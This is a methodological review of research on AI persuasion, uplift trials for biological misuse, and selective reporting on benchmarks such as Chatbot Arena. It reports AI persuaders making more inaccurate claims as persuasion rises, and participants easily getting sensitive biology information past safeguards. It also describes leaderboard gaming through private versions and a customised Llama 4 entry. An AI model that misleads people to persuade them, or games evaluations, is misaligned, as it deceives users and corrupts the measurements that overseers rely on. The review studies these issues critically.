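g = 0.44 − 0.49 × one-shot − 0.22 × politics − 0.27 × other topic + 0.22 × GPT-3 − 0.24 × Claude

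Each label is 1 or 0, as in the earlier regression on setting, so 0.44 is the predicted effect for GPT-4 in a dialogue about health. The three moderators require five slopes because model and topic have three categories each. With the intercept, the regression estimates six parameters from 12 effects.

The data are even more limited than two effects per parameter suggests. All effects from the same study share the same labels, so the labels can only explain differences between the seven studies. The table lists these studies, using details that Hölbling and colleagues published, and the value their equation gives for each.

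| AI model | Format | Topic | Effects | Participants | Value from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One-shot | Health | 2 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3 and 3.5 | One-shot | Politics | 2 | 1,608 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3 | One-shot | Propaganda (other) | 1 | 4,116 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 | One-shot | Health | 2 | 734 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4 | Dialogue | Politics | 2 | 600 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 | Dialogue | Politics | 2 | 8,411 | −0.02 |
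| Claude 3.5 | Dialogue | Quiz (other) | 1 | 708 | −0.07 |

Every GPT-3 study used one-shot messages and every Claude study used dialogue, so any difference in their results could be due to either the model or the format. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its dialogue study was about politics and its one-shot study was about health.

The largest slope, 0.49 for format, shows how the equation works around this. GPT-4's dialogue study has a value of 0.22 and its one-shot study −0.05, a gap of 0.27. The equation adjusts for topic using the GPT-3 studies, where health came out 0.22 above politics, and adding that to 0.27 gives 0.49. This assumes that topic affects a conversation with GPT-4 exactly as much as it affects a short text by GPT-3. Even the GPT-3 gap may not be due to topic, because the health study asked readers how effective they thought the messages were, while the politics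 study measured their support for a policy.

Some of the equation's predictions are also hard to believe. It predicts that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, although the test of model alone tended to favour GPT-4. For a dialogue with GPT-3 about health, which none of the seven studies included, it predicts 0.66, three times the highest value for any real study. It also puts Claude slightly behind the human persuaders in the quiz study, whose title says that language models were more persuasive. Either the equation fits that study badly or the reviewers extracted a different result from the one the paper emphasises.

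Explaining 82% of the variance is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the model fits six parameters to seven studies. In an ordinary regression on seven points, five features unrelated to the outcome would explain 83% of the variation on average. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the R² in a meta-regression measures the fall in tau² and partly adjusts for the number of parameters.

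Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn that they have very few studies relative to the number of parameters, and that the drop in heterogeneity may reflect overfitting, in which an equation fits the chance features of its data. In the abstract, they mention the small number of studies but still suggest that model, format and topic are important and that testing them one at a time may understate their influence. They also count seven one-shot effects and five dialogue effects in one place, and eight and four in another, and with so little data, recoding a single effect could change the slopes.

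As in the programming review, Egger's test found asymmetry (p = 0.018) and trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues infer a low risk of publication bias, but 12 effects are too few for either check to establish much.

### Varying the features inside one experiment

Researchers can avoid the overlap between model, format and topic by randomly assigning these features themselves. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *Science* published the study in December 2025, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes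 it as the most comprehensive evidence yet on how AI persuades.

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system that tried to change their view, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly chose the model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and whether the model received personal information about the participant. Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation.

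This design compares the two formats directly. GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.9 percentage points more in conversation than with a single message, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%.

The effect of model size was harder to isolate. Across all models, ten times more computing power in training went with a gain of 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1). Randomly assigning people to models shows which model persuades better but not why, because a bigger model may also have had better post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore post-trained the open models themselves, all in the same way, and found a gain of 1.8 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained, the gain was 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.9). Two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers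 predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

They also tested post-training aimed at persuasion. A second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one. This added 2.3 points for open models and raised a small one that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. For the companies' models, the gain averaged only 0.6 points. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points, which should ease fears about AI propaganda tailored to each voter more than fears about AI propaganda in general.

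Gains in persuasion often came with lower accuracy. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with professionals' ratings on a sample of messages, examined 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. In the average condition, opinions moved by 9.4 points and 16% of the claims were inaccurate.

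False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its inaccurate claims increased slightly but it became no more persuasive. The likelier explanation is that models make more claims when they try to be informative, and that the larger number of claims persuades people but also includes more errors.

The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't replace the meta-analysis's comparison of AI with humans. They show what makes AI more or less persuasive to paid online participants in one country who agreed to talk about politics.

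A second large study also shows that random assignment within a study doesn't settle how far its results generalise. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants, randomly assigning seven recent models and two kinds of instruction. They copied the most successful instruction from the British study word for word. In their first experiment, it gave no overall advantage, and GPT-4.1 became less persuasive with it, falling from 17.1 points to 12.7. The gains for the other three models were within the margin of error. The two teams used different models, measured opinion differently and asked about different issues, and Chen and colleagues covered only two issues. To explain why the results differ, a reviewer would again have to rely on differences between studies that weren't randomly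 assigned, with only two studies to compare.

Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with real campaign advertising. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a video advocate raised it by 13.5. The same researchers, with others, had earlier found no significant difference between Claude and campaign advertisements, and that earlier work supplied 8,411 of the 17,422 participants in the meta-analysis. Newer models may explain the change. But both comparisons used a human video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat in the newer experiment had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. A person given the same time to talk might have been as persuasive.

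### People with the same time and the same task

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 by having AI and human persuaders argue for one of ten British policy positions in the same text-chat format. They measured how far each conversation moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and 87 people selected through a 1,154-entrant persuasion tournament by 5.6. It beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

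The debaters then had eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed, to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), only when the researchers made the AI write about 50 words per message and wait about 90 seconds before replying, as the debaters did. Without these limits, the AI wrote nearly 300 words at a time and replied in under a second.

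This suggests an explanation for the older null results. Seven of the 12 effects in the meta-analysis compared single written messages, a format in which a model can't reply faster or keep adding evidence. If AI's main advantage is the amount of information it can deliver during a conversation, those studies removed it. Models also improved over the same period, so the explanation needs a direct test on older models. The limited AI was both slower and briefer, so the experiment can't show whether speed or length mattered more.

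The advantage applies to typed conversations between strangers. Participants were paid, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Canvassers who usually talk to people in person may lose some of their skill in a chat window. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

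### Opinions and actions

Even a perfect comparison of opinion change may not predict what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from British adults whom AI systems had urged to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The instruction to argue with facts was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective of eight at getting signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was only 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

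If opinions and actions respond to different things, a review that pools them mixes two questions. Of the 12 effects that Hölbling and colleagues combined, ten measured attitudes, one an intention and one actual behaviour. But the evidence that opinions and actions are unrelated is weaker than the correlations suggest, because one correlation is based on 15 conditions and the other on eight. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-condition correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, which would make any correlation hard to detect.

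Comparing AI and human persuaders directly on behaviour is safer than inferring the difference from attitudes. In the last of the 2026 experiments with human persuaders, AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when the researchers offered a new chance to donate, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect.

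## Biological misuse: trials that both sides can cite

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. Early arguments about that danger, including a 2023 dispute over the sources behind policy papers, had almost no experiments to draw on. The nearest substitute for a direct test is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system, then give both groups the same harmless or hypothetical task. The difference in performance between the groups is the uplift.

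The control group needs internet access because information that anyone could find without AI is not uplift. A chatbot that accurately recites a textbook may alarm a tester, but a determined person could have found the textbook. If 30% of volunteers succeed with AI and 28% succeed with only a search engine, the uplift is 2 percentage points.

Two such trials appeared in February 2026, and their main results seem to contradict each other. In one, novices in a laboratory were no more likely to finish a set of tasks with AI than without it. In the other, novices solving biology problems on a computer were about four times as accurate with AI. Both tested models that companies had released by about mid-2025. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can cite the first, and someone who is worried can cite the second. Either side can also cite the first trial alone, because it reports both "no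 significant difference" and a 1.4-fold benefit.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to work with AI (77) or without it (76). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks used low-risk materials to stand in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol.

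The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The control group could search the web and watch videos, but the organisers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in this group later reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusions. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before random assignment.

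Hong and colleagues preregistered one main outcome, completing all three core tasks. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The team registered its detailed analysis plan after the trial began, and cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended. The researchers did both before they knew which group was ahead, which reduces the concern that they fitted the analysis to the result.

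*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task. The counts for single tasks in this table are calculated from those percentages.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
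| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

The last row is the main result. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the p-value is 0.759. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so a few individuals could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

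No single task showed a significant difference across all 153 participants. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker than the first because people dropped out after random assignment, so those who stayed may not form comparable groups. Drop-out rates were almost equal in the two groups, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

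Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which could detect only a benefit from AI. They chose this in advance, but a conventional two-sided test would raise the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.05. They did not adjust for testing several tasks either. They did find, in a planned exploratory analysis, that the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (p = 0.02).

### "No significant effect" and "1.4-fold uplift"

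Nine finishers are too few to tell us much, but the participants recorded 279 successes on the five separate tasks. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all of these successes after the low completion rates had become clear.

An analyst with five tasks can use partial pooling, which estimates a separate effect of AI on each task but assumes that the effects come from a common distribution. The model pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when a task has less data. This is a compromise between estimating each effect independently, which ignores what the tasks have in common, and assuming that AI has exactly the same effect on all five, which is implausible.

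Suppose the average effect over all tasks is 0.2 and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2. A task with a result of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a partially pooled estimate of 0.4, halfway between its result and the average. With a standard error of 0.4, the estimate is 0.28, because the task's result gets only a fifth of the weight. The reasoning is the same as in a random-effects meta-analysis, with tasks in one trial in place of separate studies.

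The model also includes a skill level for each participant, which is clearly needed to fit the data. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, about two people in each group would have finished all three core tasks, even allowing for the rule that participants had to manage cell culture before attempting virus production. Four people in one group and five in the other did, so some capable people succeeded repeatedly. Without a term for skill, the model would treat several successes by one person as successes by different people.

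For the core sequence, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, it gave 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit of 2.62 matches that of the main result by coincidence. Finishing the core tasks therefore has an observed ratio of 0.79 and a modelled ratio of 1.32. The AI group did better at two of the three core tasks, and under the model, its lower completion rate is largely due to chance.

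That is a reasonable reading, and the team's alternative models gave similar pooled estimates. But the analysis was post hoc, and its prediction for a new task depends on how much effects vary between tasks, which can be estimated only roughly from five tasks. The "1.4-fold uplift" is therefore a best guess with an interval that includes a moderate loss. "No significant effect" is the preregistered result, and it doesn't mean the effect is zero. People who cite either result without its interval claim more than the trial can support.

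The two analyses are easy to mix up. Active Site's summary gives the raw completion rates of 5% and 7% and, in the next sentence, a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range is the modelled interval, and the interval for the observed completion rates is much wider.

Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps and found that 21 of them were each completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group. These results overlap, because someone who never starts a task also fails every later step in it, so one early advantage shows up many times. Their model of progress through the steps avoids this repeated counting and gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

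### What the trial rules out

Before the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 12% without AI and 27% with it.

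Whether the trial refutes these predictions depends on the measure. The forecasters expected AI to raise success by 15 percentage points, and the team had planned for almost 22. A standard interval for the observed difference runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher, so the trial rules out gains that large. But the forecast ratio of 2.25 and the planned ratio of 2.15 both lie well inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't exclude the relative improvement it was designed to detect. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to overestimate how many novices would succeed at all.

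Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few participants finishing, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12%.

The reassuring reading still has some basis. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result, and that the trial settled a major disagreement about how well novices do unaided. If later participants gain 15 points with newer models, the trial will provide a baseline for judging that gain.

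The trial is weaker evidence about real attacks than either side might like. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. They also worked for only eight weeks with tools that people were still learning to use, which could make AI look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

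### Four times as accurate at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems that needed only a computer. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest set. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 rules out a small effect.

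The study had two parts. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This controls for differences between people, but what they learned with AI could help them on later tasks without it, which would make the measured effect too small. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most did one long task in a randomly assigned condition. Some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical novice lacks.

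Zhang and colleagues could not hide from participants which condition they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The researchers argue that participants had little reason to cheat, since most of those doing the written tasks were hourly staff without performance bonuses. None of these flaws seems large enough to produce a fourfold difference.

The overall gain of 4.16 is unlikely to be a plain average of the score ratios on each test, because scores rose about fourfold on the test where AI made the biggest difference. It may be an odds ratio, which often looks larger than a ratio of scores. If novices got 20% right without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean they got 51% right with it, about two and a half times as many correct answers.

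A score can also multiply and still be low. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one demanding virology test, novices with AI scored 28% and experts without it scored 22%. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. AI systems working alone often beat the novices using them, the same pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found across human–AI teams in general.

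The newspaper fairly cites the virology scores as a reason for concern and the laboratory trial as a reason for doubt.

### Missing skill or bad advice

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, presents the two trials as mixed evidence and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Consistent with this, both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

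But comparing the two trials can't isolate the physical element, because they also differed in participants, outcomes and length. Some of the laboratory trial's tasks included steps at a computer, which offer a better test. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) uses the AI group's transcripts and notebooks to examine one such step in the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right components before assembling them.

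The original coding suggested that 56 of the 77 people chose correctly and only 12 of them then succeeded, which would make hands-on skill the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to work out what people used in their last attempt. Only 33 had the right components, and four of those used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. This raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to 41%.

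This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation but does not eliminate it, since 17 of those 29 still failed. The 41% is also an upper estimate for novices in general, because people who choose correctly may also be more careful at the bench. Hong and colleagues had noted that the models often gave incorrect advice on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect later trials to find greater uplift, but only a new trial can show whether better advice leads to more successes.

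In the AI group, participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

### Earlier, corporate and newer trials

The first randomised studies tested models that are long out of date. In a RAND Corporation study published in 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest assigned 15 small teams to plan a hypothetical attack with or without a language model from around the summer of 2023. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), but with so few teams the study could have detected only a very large effect.

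OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, also from 2024, describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI cautioned that statistical significance is a limited guide to risk and that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat. Both studies are useful as history, but they don't show what models from late 2026 can do.

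Companies have since reported larger gains for trained biologists. According to a narrative review posted online in mid-2026, Anthropic found that people with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 such experts, the average score was 1.7 times as high with AI (0.64) as without it (0.37). Even the best plans were not fully workable. The review found no trial that had tested experts in a physical laboratory, so the evidence on experts is less realistic than the evidence on people with less training.

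Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues published the largest planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, in July 2026. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The 139 biology participants had all taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a degree in the field.

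Some participants wrote a plan with AI from the start, some used only the internet, and a third group wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with AI the next day. Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if the difference was significant after correction for multiple tests, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Biology did not meet this standard, and only the radiological field did. Amazon then added safeguards in that field and tested again.

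Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement in the revised plans on the second day could come from AI or from four more hours of work. This would exaggerate uplift, which makes the negative result for biology more credible. But a rule with so many conditions can easily miss a modest real gain. "No material uplift" means that the results did not meet a threshold, and it does not estimate the size of the effect.

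Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with a model whose weights anyone can download, uses yet another baseline. It compares two groups of ten novices, and the control group had another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet alone. This estimates what a new release adds for people who already have a capable model, which is useful for deciding whether to release it. But if both models help a great deal, the difference will be near zero, and someone could mistake that for evidence that AI provides no uplift.

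### Why one average would mislead

| Trial | Participants | Task | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plan | Internet | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | Internet | +0.88 and +0.25 out of 10 for accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Internet, AI blocked | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
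| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer problems | Internet, AI excluded | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 experts | Written protocols | Internet | Scores of 0.64 and 0.37 |
| Gupta and colleagues (biology) | 139 people with some training | Attack plan | Internet search | No material uplift |

A random-effects meta-analysis of the ratios from the laboratory trial (1.42) and the computer trial (4.16) gives an average of about 2.5, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 7. The prediction interval, with one degree of freedom, runs from almost zero to more than 100,000. That width is appropriate, but the two trials are a poor basis for a pooled estimate, because results this different provide almost no information about what a third trial would find.

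The average of 2.5 would not describe any real situation, because it combines a modelled chance of completing physical tasks with a measure of accuracy on a screen. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who heads a research group on long-term survival, says that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." The real barriers to an attack are hard to identify, so nobody knows how much weight each kind of task should get.

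The trials also differ in their safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. In the computer study, about 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The RAND teams faced refusals, while OpenAI gave some participants a special research version. Trials with safeguards measure what an ordinary user could get, while trials without them measure what the model could contribute if the safeguards failed, so an average of their results measures neither.

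### Errors in the summaries

With results this varied, many people will rely on summaries. The mid-2026 review covers 20 papers containing 11 relevant trials, found by searching Google Scholar and company reports and by asking several AI systems for further papers. It acknowledges that it is not systematic, and its main conclusions, that novices gain a lot on computer tasks and that evidence of gains in the laboratory is weak, are reasonable. But its account of the laboratory trial contains two errors that readers can check.

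The first is a statement that no group completed all the core tasks. Nine people did, four in one group and five in the other, and that comparison is the trial's main result. A reader who believed the review would think the tasks were impossible for novices, with or without AI.

The second is a claim that AI significantly improved performance at cell culture. The AI group's higher success rate was significant only among participants who kept attending. The AI group as a whole did succeed sooner, so the claim has some basis, but the review does not specify that the improvement was in speed. Hong and colleagues may have contributed to the confusion by writing in their discussion section that AI "did improve cell culture performance".

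The review also makes some less important errors. It describes 1.42 as the improvement across all the tasks, but that figure is the prediction for a new task. It also says that OpenAI's experts gained twice as much as the students, which is true for completeness (0.82 against 0.41), but for accuracy they gained three and a half times as much. More seriously, the review infers that any uplift for novices in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous, which neither laboratory trial it cites can support. One is the trial whose interval extends to 2.62, and the other had ten participants.

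Formal papers contain mistakes too. Gupta and colleagues describe the RAND study twice in one paragraph, the second time as a test of GPT-4, although their table lists the models as anonymised. The table also credits the computer study by Zhang's team to "Arora". A reviewer who combined this table with another list, matching studies by author name, would count the same 57 novices twice.

### Trials that reviewers could pool

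Trials suitable for meta-analysis would first need a shared definition of their participants. Gupta and colleagues provide a good model by setting a minimum and a maximum level of training for each field. Trials with experts should form a separate set because they concern a different danger.

The trials would also need some tasks in common, with the same pass marks. Researchers could add newer tasks as models improve, but without the shared tasks nobody could tell whether a higher success rate came from a better model or an easier test. For each outcome, researchers should publish how many people in each group tried and how many succeeded. Reviewers could then calculate both ratios and percentage-point differences for a meta-analysis, which cannot use a verdict such as "no material uplift".

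Control groups are harder to standardise because AI is now part of ordinary search, so a control group without it is becoming artificial. One solution is to have three groups in every trial: one using the internet without AI, one using an older model that stays the same from trial to trial, and one using the new model. Comparing the new model with the internet group would keep results comparable with earlier studies, and comparing it with the older model would show what the new release adds. Every report should also state which model versions participants used, how much training they had, and whether safeguards were on.

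The strongest argument for pooling is that it increases the sample size. The rate in Hong's control group was 6.6%. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%, with the same one-sided test, researchers would need about 350 people in each group. Pooling four or five trials the size of Hong's would be enough, if their organisers published all of them, including any with disappointing results.

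That is expensive but not unrealistic. The METR post puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and describes skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post proposes a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each release. With shared tasks and controls, two or three years of such trials could provide the numbers that no single trial can.

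## Unreported runs in benchmarks and company evaluations

An eight-week laboratory trial needs a large staff, so outsiders may well hear about it even if its organisers never publish. Scoring a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, is usually much cheaper. A developer can score dozens of versions, publish one number and leave no public record of the rest. The effect resembles publication bias within a single report.

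A team can train the same design from several random starting points, save versions at different stages of training, vary the instructions or the number of attempts per question, and decide which benchmarks to report. Most of these choices are sensible, since the team wants to release its best model. The problem arises when the team picks a version by its score and then publishes the same score as a measure of how good that version is.

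### The best of ten equal versions

Suppose a team tests ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200, and the test's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each version has a 16% chance of scoring above 1,210, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 1,215, or 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, although it is no better than the other nine.

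| Equally good versions tried | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

Only independent errors matter here, because an easy test lifts all ten scores equally and doesn't affect which version wins. The team can remove the luck by testing the winner again on fresh material, where its expected score is 1,200. Averaging the old and new results would still leave the score about 8 points too high.

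### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which bases the chance that one model beats another only on the gap between their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The site was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the site's paid evaluation service has annualized revenue of $100 million.

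*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records of 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. Companies could test private versions of their models on the site without publishing every score. To find these versions, the researchers collected 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta before its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. They attributed 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon.

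These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify itself. The three months also covered Meta's preparations for a launch. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, or at its research arm. They disclose this and say they began investigating after their own model seemed to appear in few match-ups.

To see how much a second entry could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap this large between identical models would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time. But a company can gain from this chance variation by submitting twice and keeping the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere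 model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce.

Ranks can be less stable than scores. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. Both models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4. They must have been almost tied, so their order meant very little.

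### How much did selection add?

Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing and now estimate that the best of 20 different versions would score about 50 points above a single entry. A summary box in their paper still gives an older estimate of 100 points from ten versions. Arena criticized the older figure because it depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

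The two estimates measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the simulation mixes the choice of a better model with lucky error in its score. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, where only luck matters, Singh's formula gives an upper limit of 17.7 points. The exact expectation is about 14, so the two sides hardly disagree about how much luck adds.

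Singh's team and the operators disagree about versions whose true scores differ. Suppose the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh's team uses as an illustration, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring version would score about 47 points above the average, with about 43 of those points from a real advantage and 4 from luck. The operators are therefore right that most of the gain could remain after new votes, and that helping a company find its best model is a proper use of a test.

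But "best" here means best liked by the site's visitors. A company that uses their votes to pick from 50 versions will tend to get the one that suits those visitors, which may be no better at anything else. The site's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. They added the downloadable version separately and wrote that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the first score was relying on a test of a different version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports, in the abstract of its conference version, that one company tested 27 private versions before making a single model public, in second place.

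Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' prompts. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with 70% of its examples from the site, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, against 23.5% for a model trained without them. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen with human voters. Singh's team points to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and those from human votes. That supports using ArenaHard as a stand-in for human voters when comparing ordinary models, but the correlation could be weaker for models trained on the site's own data.

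### What the operators changed

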